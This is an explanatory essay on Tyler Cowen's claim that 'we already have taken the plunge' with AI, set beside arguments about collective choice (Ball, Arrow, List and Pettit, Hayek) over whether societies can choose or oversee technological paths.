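# Tyler Cowen's "We Already Have Taken the Plunge" and Whether Societies Can Choose or Oversee Technological Paths

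## What Cowen claimed

A technological path is the sequence of technologies that a society develops and adopts, including their form, order and timing. Historians, economists and philosophers have long argued over whether societies choose such paths. Some hold that a society can decide, through its laws and government, which technologies to pursue or leave alone. Others hold that paths emerge from the separate acts of inventors, firms, customers and rival states, without anyone choosing the overall path. Artificial intelligence has made the dispute practical, because some researchers, politicians and company heads now want to slow or redirect the technology, while others doubt that anyone can.

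The American economist Tyler Cowen took a position close to the doubters' in March 2023, when he wrote of AI that "we already have taken the plunge". Cowen is a professor at George Mason University in Virginia, faculty director of the Mercatus Center there, and a columnist for The Free Press, an online magazine. In his best-known book, *The Great Stagnation*, he argued that progress in the United States had slowed because the country had used up the easy gains of earlier inventions. He returns to this idea in his writing on AI. According to the Italian newspaper Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c'è la sfida*, he also sits on a council of economic advisers to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

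### The post of March 2023

The sentence comes from the end of *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which Cowen published on 27 March 2023 on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with the economist Alex Tabarrok. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about four months earlier.

Cowen starts with the claim that, for his whole lifetime "and a bit more", the United States has dominated much of the world, which kept Americans physically safe, and no truly radical technological change has taken place. He writes that nearly all Americans, apart from the very old and those drafted to fight in Korea or Vietnam, have lived in a bubble "outside of history". The arrival of the internet does not count as radical here because Cowen's standard is the change of the early twentieth century. In a talk that Fortune (2026) reported in May, he compared his audience with his grandmother,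 who was born in 1905 and saw the car, the aeroplane, radio and television arrive in the first fifty years of her life. He told them that nobody in the room was old enough to have lived through anything as radical.

In the 2023 post, Cowen expects AI to end the technological half of this quiet period. The geopolitical half might end too, depending on how Ukraine and Taiwan fare. He thinks hardly anyone is ready for what he calls "moving" history, and his example is the printing press. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped bring on the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying world history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, though he grants that the harm will be large in absolute terms.

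Nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had much idea of what would follow, and Cowen thinks nobody today is in a better position with AI. He criticizes people who assign a high probability to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of this for many years, and LessWrong, the forum where much of the case was developed. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including theirs, instead of trying to refute their arguments one by one. He thinks people talk themselves into gloom because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a changed world would work, so the longer they reason about the future from scratch, the worse it looks. At some point, he writes, one's "inner Hayekian" should step in, a reference to the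 economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no single mind can gather the knowledge on which a society runs.

Cowen nonetheless supports safety research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He has funded some of this work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen then raises an objection to his own view: would you board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land? He answers that people cannot stay off the plane, because the quiet period is ending anyway and "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". For him, the useful question is what people get in exchange for the upheaval. He argues that AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other dangers to humanity's survival, and perhaps a longer spell of American leadership, while waiting would bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also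 sees no prospect of an international agreement, given that governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Finally, he wonders what kind of civilisation would turn away from more intelligence, and whether such a society might perish with or without AI.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" and repeats the advice a few lines later. He then writes that "we already have taken the plunge" and adds, "We designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge."

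### The argument, step by step

Cowen wrote a blog post and did not number his premises. A fair reconstruction has five of them.

1. Nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical technology. A detailed prediction of catastrophe from AI therefore deserves little weight, as does any other detailed prediction.
2. The long calm is ending whatever Americans decide about AI. Nobody can choose to keep things as they were.
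3. Governments cannot agree on a joint halt, and China would go ahead if the United States waited. Americans would then face the same technology in a less favourable form.
4. A confident civilisation does not turn away from more intelligence. Refusal would be a sign of decline and might hasten it.
5. A decentralised society, in which many independent people, firms and institutions may act without central permission, exists partly so that it can make leaps of this kind.

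From these Cowen concludes that Americans should go ahead with AI.

Agnosticism alone does not support Cowen's conclusion. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, predictions of abundance are as poor a reason to continue as predictions of ruin are to stop. Cowen therefore also relies on a judgement about the past, that fire and printing turned out well on balance although nobody could have known they would. This is effectively a sixth premise, and it lets him expect more good than harm while professing ignorance of the future. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this move from uncertainty to reassurance in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he estimated the existential risk from AI at 33 per cent.

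Cowen's premise about the end of the calm could mean that AI will arrive whatever Americans do. It could also mean, more weakly, that the world is about to become turbulent for several reasons, so giving up AI would not bring the old safety back. His wording mostly fits the weaker meaning. He writes that we are going ahead with "something (if only chaos)", and that if "we do nothing" we may quite possibly get nothing for our trouble. Warning against doing nothing assumes that doing nothing is possible. In the passage on civilisation, he asks whether readers really want to "press the button" that would give them a timid America, which also assumes that they could press it.

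Cowen's post is less fatalistic than its last lines suggest, because through most of it he treats refusal as possible but a bad choice.

### Four claims in the closing lines

The last lines run together four claims that need different kinds of support.

Cowen's descriptive claim is that AI development is already well under way. This was plainly true in March 2023 and is even more so now.

Cowen also recommends that we go ahead with AI. This recommendation depends on values as well as facts, and his premises about China, civilisation and the benefits of AI are all relevant to it.

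The phrase "already have taken" also suggests that the leap cannot be undone, though Cowen does not say so explicitly. The plainest statement of this claim came from the editor at The Free Press, signing as BW, who introduced the reprint (Cowen 2023) as an argument that AI, like fire and the printing press, "cannot and will not be stopped". Many readers will have met the post with this introduction, which makes a much stronger claim than anything in the post itself.

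Finally, Cowen claimed that Americans built, or at least put up with, a society in which private people and firms can do this sort of thing without asking permission.

Cowen's report that AI development has started does not entail that it should continue or that it cannot be stopped. Suppose a couple have begun to knock through the wall between their kitchen and dining room. Whether they should carry on depends on other matters, such as whether the wall holds up the bedroom. They can also still stop, prop up the ceiling and fill in the hole, though this would cost money and leave them with a worse wall than before. To show that they could not stop, one would have to add a further fact, such as that the ceiling is already coming down or that the builder next door means to break through from the other side. Cowen's remarks about China play the same role as the builder next door, and his post's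 case for irreversibility depends far more on them than on the fact that AI development has started. He has kept to this point since. The standfirst of *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (Cowen, 2026) is that the government is tempted to brake but America's enemies will not.

The plunge metaphor obscures the difference between two possible meanings of "it cannot be undone." The phrase might mean that people cannot unlearn how to build large language models, which is hard to dispute. Or it might mean that nobody can prevent the next, larger model, which is a claim about what governments and companies will do from now on. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find and easy to mistake for evidence for the second.

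If the strong claim about possibility were true, the recommendation would be pointless, because people could not avoid doing what it advises. For both sentences to matter, "the plunge" has to be read as a long series of decisions, some already made and others still open, with "we should" applying to the open ones. "We should" also has something to do with attitude, because Cowen says his change of question helps him "come to terms" with AI, and people can come to terms with things they did not choose.

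"Designed/tolerated" is harder to interpret, because the slash joins two different histories. People who design a society to make technological leaps have that purpose in advance and build for it, for example by writing patent law or limiting the state's power to license inventions. People who tolerate such a society only leave it alone, perhaps with regret, perhaps without having thought about it. The words that follow, "so we could take the plunge", state a purpose, which fits design naturally. It fits toleration only if people knew what the arrangement might lead to and accepted the risk for the sake of the gains. Neither verb covers the possibility that the society grew up for unrelated reasons and its openness to AI is a by-product that nobody intended or weighed.

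The choice of verb matters to the question of whether societies can choose their technological path. If Americans designed their institutions to permit leaps, they made at least one very large collective choice about technology by setting the rules, and people who design rules can usually revise them. If Americans merely tolerated the institutions, they can in principle stop tolerating them. In both cases, the claim about institutions is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing about the path is open to decision. The two fit easily only if the institutions arose as a by-product, and then the "we" in Cowen's sentence did nothing. Whether such a "we" exists is a separate question.

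### Choosing, steering, restraining, overseeing

People who ask whether a society can "control" a technology may mean any of four things, and the example of the car shows how much they differ.

Choosing a path, in the full sense, means comparing whole destinations and committing to one. A country would have done this around 1900 if it had drawn up two futures, one with motorways and suburbs and the other with trams and dense towns, and put them to a vote. Steering is deliberate collective action that changes the direction, order or speed of a path without settling where it ends. A government steers when it taxes petrol, pays for bus lanes or gives manufacturers a deadline for cleaner engines. Restraint means not developing or not using a technology that is feasible and that some people have reason to want, as when a town closes its old centre to cars although many residents would like to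 drive there. Oversight means watching, testing, licensing and correcting. Examples include driving tests, crash tests, number plates and recalls of faulty brakes, which officials can run without a view on how many cars there should be.

The four sometimes overlap. A crash test that small, cheap cars cannot pass will change what manufacturers build, so oversight becomes steering even if regulators did not intend it. But the four occur separately often enough for the distinction to matter. A country can inspect every car on its roads without ever having decided to rely on cars. Evidence that no society ever chose the car is therefore not evidence about whether driving tests work.

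Cowen rejects a halt to AI development but accepts a good deal of oversight. In a March 2026 column, which Marginal Revolution (2026) excerpted, he described how the United States supervises AI without a dedicated federal law. The large AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. They know that an alarming product would bring formal and stricter rules, so they prefer to show products that are relatively safe. Cowen called this "off the books" regulation and thought it had worked relatively well. Part of his reason was that a law passed in 2024 would already be out of date, since few outsiders then worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He did not expect the arrangement to last, because someone would eventually demand a formal answer about what the rules allow. He thought a public quarrel between Anthropic and the defence secretary,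 Pete Hegseth, had made this likely to happen sooner.

Cowen went further in the same month. He trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any government, but he thinks a government that feels it has no control will "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore favors giving officials a permanent way to interfere, both to prevent a takeover and to improve safety somewhat, as long as it does not give them too much control.

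Cowen's programme also includes some steering. He ends another column, posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), by calling for "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism", where accelerationism is the view that technological change should go faster. He also wants careful military procurement, so that the advances serve national security, and some anti-war suspicion of the American state, because he thinks the greatest danger is that the government with the most powerful AI turns into "the bad guy itself". He then asks readers whether they think "we can pull that off", which he would have no reason to ask if he believed that technology simply takes its course. Cowen wants to influence who holds the technology and what they use it for, but he opposes restraint and aims most of his precaution at the state.

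### "Not much"

In August 2026 Cowen returned to the subject in The Free Press, under the headline "Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution". A friend had asked in a group chat what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and Cowen answered, "Not much." He writes that political and economic circumstances can speed it up or slow it down, but he expects "the logic of artificial intelligence" to influence its pace more than anything else.

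This is the closest he comes to the claim about possibility, and it is still weaker than the headline. "Not much" is a forecast about which forces are strong enough to matter. He leaves room for something to slow AI, and in his remark about circumstances he concedes that politics has some effect on timing. How much that effect matters depends on the timescale. A two-year delay is negligible next to the centuries over which printing changed Europe, but it could be most of what someone is asking for if they want time to test a system before its makers build a stronger one.

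Cowen opens the column with financial evidence. He mentions fears of an AI bubble and the $35 billion that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, lost in two weeks of July. He then points out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, and that builders kept building homes after the housing bubble burst some years later. He allows that one or more of the large AI companies may well go bankrupt, but says the foundation on which they build their models will survive and keep growing.

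These are good examples of technologies and industries that survived the ruin of their investors, but not of technologies that survived an attempt to stop them. The people who sold internet shares in 2000 wanted their money back and did not object to the internet. A crash also leaves behind the knowledge and equipment, often at lower prices, whereas a law against large training runs would restrict the use of both. The precedents make it likely that AI would outlast a crash, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if governments or the leading companies set out to slow it.

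A few weeks later, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and that President Trump played down the danger. In Domani's account, Cowen replied that the proposal was only a brief, apparent pause before further acceleration. If he is right, the companies would be changing the timing of AI's path but not its direction, which is still a weak form of steering.

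## Whether there is a "we" that can choose

Cowen wrote that "we" had taken the plunge, and people who want to slow AI down say that "we" should stop. Both claims presuppose that someone can choose for a great many people. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, denied in *On Technological Destiny* (2024) that anyone can make such a choice.

### Ball's argument

Ball was answering Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that enforces competition and consumer law. Khan had told the comedian Jon Stewart in an interview, "There's no inevitable outcome here. We are the decisionmakers". She concluded that "we" should use policy to keep new technologies on a course that benefits Americans and protects them from risks.

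Ball replies that questions such as "what are we accelerating towards?" would make sense if humanity were a single mind. Since it is not, he thinks nobody governs "the world" in any meaningful sense, and people have nowhere to vote on whether they want the changes that advanced AI will bring. He thinks part of the confusion comes from English, where sentences need a subject and speakers are therefore tempted to invent someone who acts.

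Ball also explains why he is content that no collective "we" makes these decisions. Borrowing from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, he describes people who see the untidiness of a free society, dream of arranging it properly, and want the government to make their private dream compulsory. But people have different dreams, and Ball thinks such dreams tend to turn out badly in practice. He therefore wants the state to be an umpire that enforces basic rules and keeps any single agenda from dominating. He thinks a world government is neither feasible nor desirable, however intelligent AI becomes. He places his hope in the individual "you", who does exist and can build tools, develop ideas and persuade others.

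Ball makes one claim about whether a collective chooser exists and another about whether one would be good. A warning against a collective chooser is needed only if one could exist. His warning about private dreams matters only if some group could take control of the state and enforce its dream, and that group would then have decided something about technology for everyone else.

Khan and Ball also seem to have different groups in mind. Khan's "we" most naturally means American officials, or Americans acting through them, and those officials have staff, budgets and legal powers. Ball's reply is about humanity, which has none of these. Even if he is right about humanity, the Federal Trade Commission could still be able to make a company change its product.

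Ball would also like government to write technical standards for AI agents, check the world's open-source software for bugs, and let people prove facts about their identity without revealing anything else. He refuses to choose a destination for AI, but some of these proposals would mildly steer it. For example, a standard for how AI agents communicate would affect which agents companies build.

### Three kinds of individualism

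Ball's suspicion of the word "we" has a long history in the social sciences, where it is called methodological individualism. This doctrine holds that scholars should explain social events by the actions and beliefs of individuals. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the name in 1908, and the sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber did not object to people saying that a state has plans or that a company suffers losses. He only wanted sociologists to treat such bodies as the result of what particular people do, because only people act for reasons that an observer can understand. For example, apologizing for a cough is an action, which we understand once we know what the person meant by it, while the cough itself is only behaviour.

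Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper gave the doctrine its political importance in the 1940s. Hayek used it to argue for modesty about economic planning. Popper wrote that we should never be satisfied with explanations in terms of "so-called 'collectives'" such as states, nations or races. Both men feared that collectivist habits of thought led to totalitarianism. Weber had warned against mixing method and politics in this way, calling it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to think that an individualist method involves individualist values. Schumpeter's version was more modest still, meaning only that pure economic theory starts from individuals and their wants.

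People now use the same name for three different theses. The first, about what exists, is that individuals are the only agents. The economist Ludwig von Mises illustrated it by writing that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. The second, about explanation, is that anyone explaining a war or a market crash must trace it to what individuals did and believed. The third, a moral thesis, is that only individuals count. Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007), criticizes Mises and John Watkins, a student of Popper's, for conflating the first two. The economist Pierre Lemieux, in a post for Econlib (2022), presented the explanatory and moral theses together as the beliefs that separate classical liberals and libertarians from socialists and conservatives.

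None of these theses implies the others. Someone who believes that only individuals matter can support a ban on a poisonous paint because the ban keeps individuals alive. Someone who believes that states are agents can still think that a state's interests have no moral weight of their own. A historian can explain a statute entirely through the beliefs and bargains of the legislators who voted for it, and the statute is still a collective decision.

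It is hard to describe what Mises's hangman does without mentioning institutions. If he hanged the same man on his own initiative, he would be a murderer, so an account of his act has to include the court that passed sentence and the office he holds. Hodgson argues more generally that nobody has yet explained a social event by individuals alone, because every successful explanation also includes relations between them, such as property, contract or a shared language. If an explanation can include those relations, it can also include the relation between a legislator, a voting rule and an official who enforces the result. Most people mean little more than this when they say that a country decided something.

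The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, think that explanations should stay at the level of the group when a pattern would persist whichever individuals were involved. Suppose that for forty years, under six directors, a drug regulator has rejected every sedative that damages the liver. The agency's legal duty, rather than the directors' private motives, explains nearly all of this record. Ball also writes at the level of the institution when he complains about what the Department of Justice, "over multiple presidential administrations, believes" about the American economy.

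The explanatory thesis does contain a useful warning for anyone who hopes for collective choice. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, because each would rather benefit from the efforts of the others. The political theorist Jon Elster used this point against Marxists who assumed that workers would revolt because revolution was in their interest. A worker who expects to be better off after the revolution still has a good reason not to join it. Similarly, an argument that humanity would be better off if AI developed more slowly does not by itself give any particular person, company or government a reason to slow down. Anyone who makes that argument also has to explain who would act and why.

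### From "no single mind" to "no decision"

A group can make decisions without having a common mind. A jury of twelve can convict a defendant, and a company's directors can close a factory by a vote of nine to four. Ball is right that humanity is not a single mind, but his conclusion that no "we" decides where technology goes also depends on the false premise that only a single mind can decide.

Frontier AI comes out of decisions of this kind. Companies with large staffs train frontier models, not a single "you", and their executives and boards decide how much to spend on chips and when to release the result. Ball's individual who builds tools and persuades people does exist, but the organisations that set the pace of AI are groups that already make decisions collectively.

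A defender of Ball could better argue that a committee's outcome may only reflect its procedure and not a choice by the group, since another procedure might have produced a different outcome from the same people with the same opinions. Lemieux has a similar point in mind when he uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to argue against picturing society as one big individual.

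### What Arrow's theorem shows

The Marquis de Condorcet described this difficulty in 1785. Suppose a doctor, an engineer and a shopkeeper must decide whether to ban a technology, license it or leave it alone. The doctor prefers a ban, then licences, then leaving it alone. The engineer prefers licences, then leaving it alone, then a ban. The shopkeeper prefers leaving it alone, then a ban, then licences, because she thinks licences only protect big firms, whereas a ban hits everyone equally.

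The doctor and the shopkeeper prefer a ban to licences. The doctor and the engineer prefer licences to leaving the technology alone. The engineer and the shopkeeper prefer leaving it alone to a ban. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the three pick, two of them would prefer something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also determine the result. If the group first votes between a ban and licences, the ban wins but then loses to leaving the technology alone. The final result is a ban if the first vote is between licences and leaving it alone, because licences win that vote and then lose to the ban.

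In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is more than a quirk of majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning people's rankings into one ranking for the group and asked which methods meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out as follows:

- The method must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It must produce a proper ranking, never a circle.
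- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Each condition looks modest. Arrow showed that once there are three or more options, no method can meet all five.

From this, the political scientist William Riker drew the sweeping conclusion in 1982 that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Eli Dourado likewise writes in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that there is no "will of the people", at least if the phrase implies what we normally call rationality. On this reading, it makes no sense to say that Americans wanted the car, or to complain that they never wanted AI.

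Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, so it does not cover a simple vote for or against a limit on some technology, although somebody still has to decide which limit to put to the vote. The theorem also requires a voting method to work for every possible set of opinions, and a method that fails this test may still usually work. Christian List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), reports that if every combination of rankings is equally likely, majority voting over three options produces a cycle, with each option losing to another, in just under 9 per cent of cases in a large group.

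Real opinions are less random than that. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that circles disappear if an odd number of voters agree on how the options line up, say from strictest to loosest, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the voter in the middle then beats every other option. The shopkeeper breaks this pattern because she ranks the middle option last. If she decided that a licence was better than a ban, because it is at least halfway to freedom, licences would beat both other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves opinions towards this pattern. AI is probably a hard case because people disagree about safety, jobs, China and the power of the companies all at once, and these issues cannot be placed on a single line.

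Arrow also required the method to use only rankings. Voters provide more information when they give each option a grade, and some methods that use grades avoid his result.

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan raised a different objection, asking why anyone should expect a group to have consistent preferences, as an individual does. His objection is awkward for people who use Arrow's theorem to defend individualism. If groups have no minds, it is unsurprising that they fail a test designed for minds, and the failure does not show whether they can make decisions.

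Arrow's theorem therefore weakens the claim that a law expresses what the people as a whole wanted. It does not affect the more ordinary claim that a legislature followed its rules and passed a law, which officials will now enforce. The theorem also does not support leaving technology alone, since that was one of the options in the example and two of the three citizens preferred licences to it.

### A vote that contradicts itself

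Legislators usually have to give reasons as well as rank options, which creates a further difficulty. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took the problem from legal scholars, who had noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose three legislators agree that they should limit a technology if and only if it is dangerous and the limit is enforceable. They vote as follows.

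| | Is the technology dangerous? | Is the limit enforceable? | Adopt the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator C | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

Each legislator is consistent, but by majority vote they accept that the technology is dangerous and that the limit is enforceable, and still reject the limit, even though all three agree that it follows from those two claims. This happens because A and B think the technology is dangerous, A and C think the limit is enforceable, and only A thinks both.

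Conflicts like the one in this example are easier to produce than Condorcet's circles. List calculates that they would occur in about a quarter of cases in a large group if every combination of judgements were equally likely, though this figure is not based on real votes. List and Pettit also proved a general result similar to Arrow's. No method can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

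The legislators can avoid this by treating some questions differently from others. They can vote only on the reasons and derive the decision on the limit from the results. The legislature then finds that the technology is dangerous and the limit enforceable, so it adopts the limit. Alternatively, they can vote only on the limit and keep their reasons private, in which case the limit fails. Either procedure gives the legislature a definite, consistent position.

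Voting on the reasons produces a law that two of the three legislators think mistaken, and it can even produce a decision that everyone opposes. List and Pettit describe three workers who might give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device is effective, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase even though voting on the reasons approves it. The procedure also gives people a reason to vote insincerely. Legislator B, who considers the limit unenforceable, can defeat it by pretending to believe that the technology is harmless. And before anyone votes, somebody has to decide which questions count as the reasons.

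Voting only on the limit avoids these troubles, but the legislature cannot explain its decision. If campaigners ask what would change its mind, B will tell them to find a better means of enforcement and C will tell them to prove the danger, but the legislature as a body has no answer.

Voting directly on the limit may also be worse at getting the facts right than voting separately on its two premises. List considers members who each have a 65 per cent chance of judging any one premise correctly. If the technology is dangerous and the limit is enforceable, each member has only a 42 per cent chance of judging both premises correctly (0.65 times 0.65). In a chamber of 101 such members who judge independently, a direct vote would pass the limit only about 6 per cent of the time, while separate votes on the premises would give the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Members of political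 parties do not judge independently, so these figures overstate both how badly a real parliament would do with a direct vote and how well it would do with separate votes.

List also describes the reverse case. The experts on a space agency's board may be able to tell that a shuttle is unsafe but not agree on which part is faulty. If they vote part by part, every part passes and the shuttle flies. A committee that voted on the dangers of AI one at a time could make the same mistake if most members thought something would go wrong but no single danger convinced a majority.

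The legislators could instead let a chairman settle conflicts, which gives one member more power than the rest. Or they could act only on what all of them accept, in which case A, B and C would decide nothing. Deadlock over a new technology usually means that the technology goes ahead.

### Groups as agents

A group agent is an organised body that can form judgements and act on them. List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that such agents really exist, over and above their members. The three legislators help to show why. If they vote on the reasons, their legislature holds that the limit is justified although most of its members do not. To work out the legislature's position, one would need to know its voting procedure as well as what each member thinks about the limit.

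Group agency does not require a mind separate from those of the group's members. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that it has "individualistic" foundations. A legislature can act because people attend, follow its rules, record their decisions and notice when a new decision conflicts with an old one. Philosophers have hardly begun to ask whether such a body also has free will, and *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) mentions very few detailed discussions. But people who want to limit a technology probably don't need an answer, because what they need is a body that can weigh reasons and whose decisions change what people do.

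The account also provides a test for any "we". Anyone who uses the word should be able to say who belongs to the group, how it makes decisions and who carries them out. Congress and Anthropic pass easily. Americans in general pass only through institutions such as Congress, and humanity fails. So Ball is right about humanity, but his argument does not extend to the United States, where Khan worked.

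### Communities that choose for themselves

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd shares Ball's doubts about a "we" that includes everybody, but he looks for a smaller one. His model is the Amish, a Christian people in North America who live by a rule called the Ordnung. They consider whether each technology, from roller skates to power tools, would fit or undermine that rule, and different Amish communities reach somewhat different answers. The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), where it means the choices cultures make about which technologies to adopt.

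Boyd thinks individuals are too small to make such choices well. For example, parents who do not want their child to have a phone will find it much easier to hold out if the child's friends do not have phones either. Arranging that takes a group of families, such as a dozen who know each other. Ball's "you" could persuade the other families, as he recommends, but the families would then have made the decision as a "we".

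Boyd is also wary of attempts to consult everyone. With money from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot interview some 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer contested moral questions, and combined the results into a map of which values people thought wiser in which situations. 89 per cent of participants agreed that the map treated their preferred value fairly. Boyd admires the work, but he cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's warning that power belongs to those who determine what the alternatives are. Similarly, whoever arranged the votes of the doctor, the engineer and the shopkeeper could determine the result.

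The Amish are good evidence that a group without a state, an army or even a common headquarters can make deliberate decisions about technology and keep to them. They are weaker evidence that a group could do the same with AI, because refusal works best when a technology mostly affects the people who use it. An Amish community can decline to own cars, but it cannot stop its neighbours from driving past its farms. A village that gave up chatbots would still face whatever AI does to its wages or the security of its bank.

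Boyd sees part of this difficulty. No village can impose the complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons that he wants, and he says the most he and his readers can do is press their representatives for partial measures. He also admits that the "we" may sometimes not be coherent enough to decide, for example, how ChatGPT should reason about values or even how a public school district should use AI. He proposes leaving more decisions to states and local bodies and rebuilding communities that have fallen apart. This would produce more groups able to choose for themselves, but it would not give any of them a say over what an AI company builds elsewhere.

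### What remains at world scale

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but he objects to treating this as permanent. He argues that the way people act together on a large scale can change, and that the trend is towards more deliberate action. A civilisation that could form intentions would be able to choose among possible technologies. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that takes power away from humans.

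If List and Pettit are right about what makes a group an agent, Kulveit must be right that the capacity to act collectively can grow, because people can create new procedures. Several governments now rule 300 million people or more, which none did two thousand years ago. But states of that size took centuries to form, often by conquest, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a world body might become able to act decades too late to influence the models released in 2030.

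Growth would not address Ball's other claim, that a world government is undesirable. A body strong enough to stop a technology everywhere could do much else, and its subjects could not emigrate to escape it. This objection does not depend on any theory about minds or agents, and it would become more serious if Kulveit's hopes came true.

For now, the individualist objection holds at world scale, but for a simpler reason than Ball's. The three legislators agreed on who had a vote, what they were voting on and whether the losers had to obey. Nobody has settled these matters for humanity. If each state had one vote, Iceland would count as much as India. Giving each person a vote would give India and China together about a third of the total, and it is hard to imagine the United States obeying the result. Under a treaty, a state that dislikes the terms can usually refuse to sign, which leads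 to the same deadlock as requiring the legislators to agree unanimously.

The world, then, lacks a body with authority over states, but having many minds doesn't prevent it from forming one, since every parliament has many minds too. A limit on frontier AI would need the consent only of the few governments and companies that can build such systems, or that control the chips and electricity they run on. Each can already make decisions, and each could accept a limit on condition that the others did. No single "we" would then have chosen the limit, and each party would have to keep deciding whether to honor it.

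## How paths arise that nobody planned

Nobody negotiated the spread of the railway or the telephone the way governments and AI companies might one day negotiate a limit on frontier AI. Their spread was still quite orderly. Railway companies could usually buy enough iron and coal, although no office worked out how much the world would need. Hayek explained how people can produce this kind of order without a plan. Some recent writers go much further and hold that physics and economics determine which technologies people develop, and roughly when. The economist Brian Arthur, however, showed that small early accidents can decide which of two technologies wins.

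### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists had misunderstood what an economy has to do. Finding the best use for resources would be pure calculation if one person knew everybody's wants, every resource and every method of production, but nobody does. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Official statistics lose this knowledge because compilers have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. A planning board would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

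That man has the opposite problem, since he knows little about the rest of the world. Hayek thought prices make up for this. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. Either way the price rises, and firms start using less of it. Some switch to other materials, whose prices then rise too, so the users of those materials also adjust. Hardly any of these people know what happened, and Hayek thought it significant that they don't need to know whether a new use or a closed mine made tin scarce.

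Hayek was writing about the use of resources, but his argument applies more strongly to technology. A planner choosing between the car and the tram in 1900 would have had to know how cheap engines would become, where people would want to live, and what farmers would do with a lorry. Most of this knowledge did not exist anywhere yet, because people acquired it by building and driving cars.

Oversight requires far less of this knowledge. Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though he thought choosing them would be hard. Judging whether a fuel additive is poisonous takes scientific knowledge of this kind. Prices also leave out some costs. When tin becomes scarce, its users bid up the price. Nobody bids for the clean air that a tin smelter uses up, so the price of tin includes that cost only if a law makes the smelter pay.

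### Order without a designer

The other half of Hayek's argument goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson. He wrote that nations "stumble upon establishments" that result from human action but not from human design (quoted on the Online Library of Liberty's page on Ferguson). Hayek called such a pattern a spontaneous order. Language is an easy example, since millions of speakers shaped English without designing it.

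Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, compared making such an order to growing a crystal. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing each molecule, but can create the conditions in which one will form. The chemist then controls the crystal's general character but not the position of any particular molecule.

In a society, the conditions that shape the order are rules, and Hayek considered the rules of law people's chief means of deliberately influencing it. People who simply try to earn more will produce some kind of order, but he thought a good one required the right rules, some of which the state has to enforce because each person would gain by ignoring them. He expected improvements to come more from small experiments than from a redesign of the whole. He also opposed trying to improve a spontaneous order by directly commanding the people in it, because the official giving the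 commands doesn't know what they know.

Hayek's position therefore allows governments to steer technology, but only through general rules. They could pass a law that makes every carmaker pay for injuries from bad brakes, for example, but not command one carmaker to build 40,000 small lorries.

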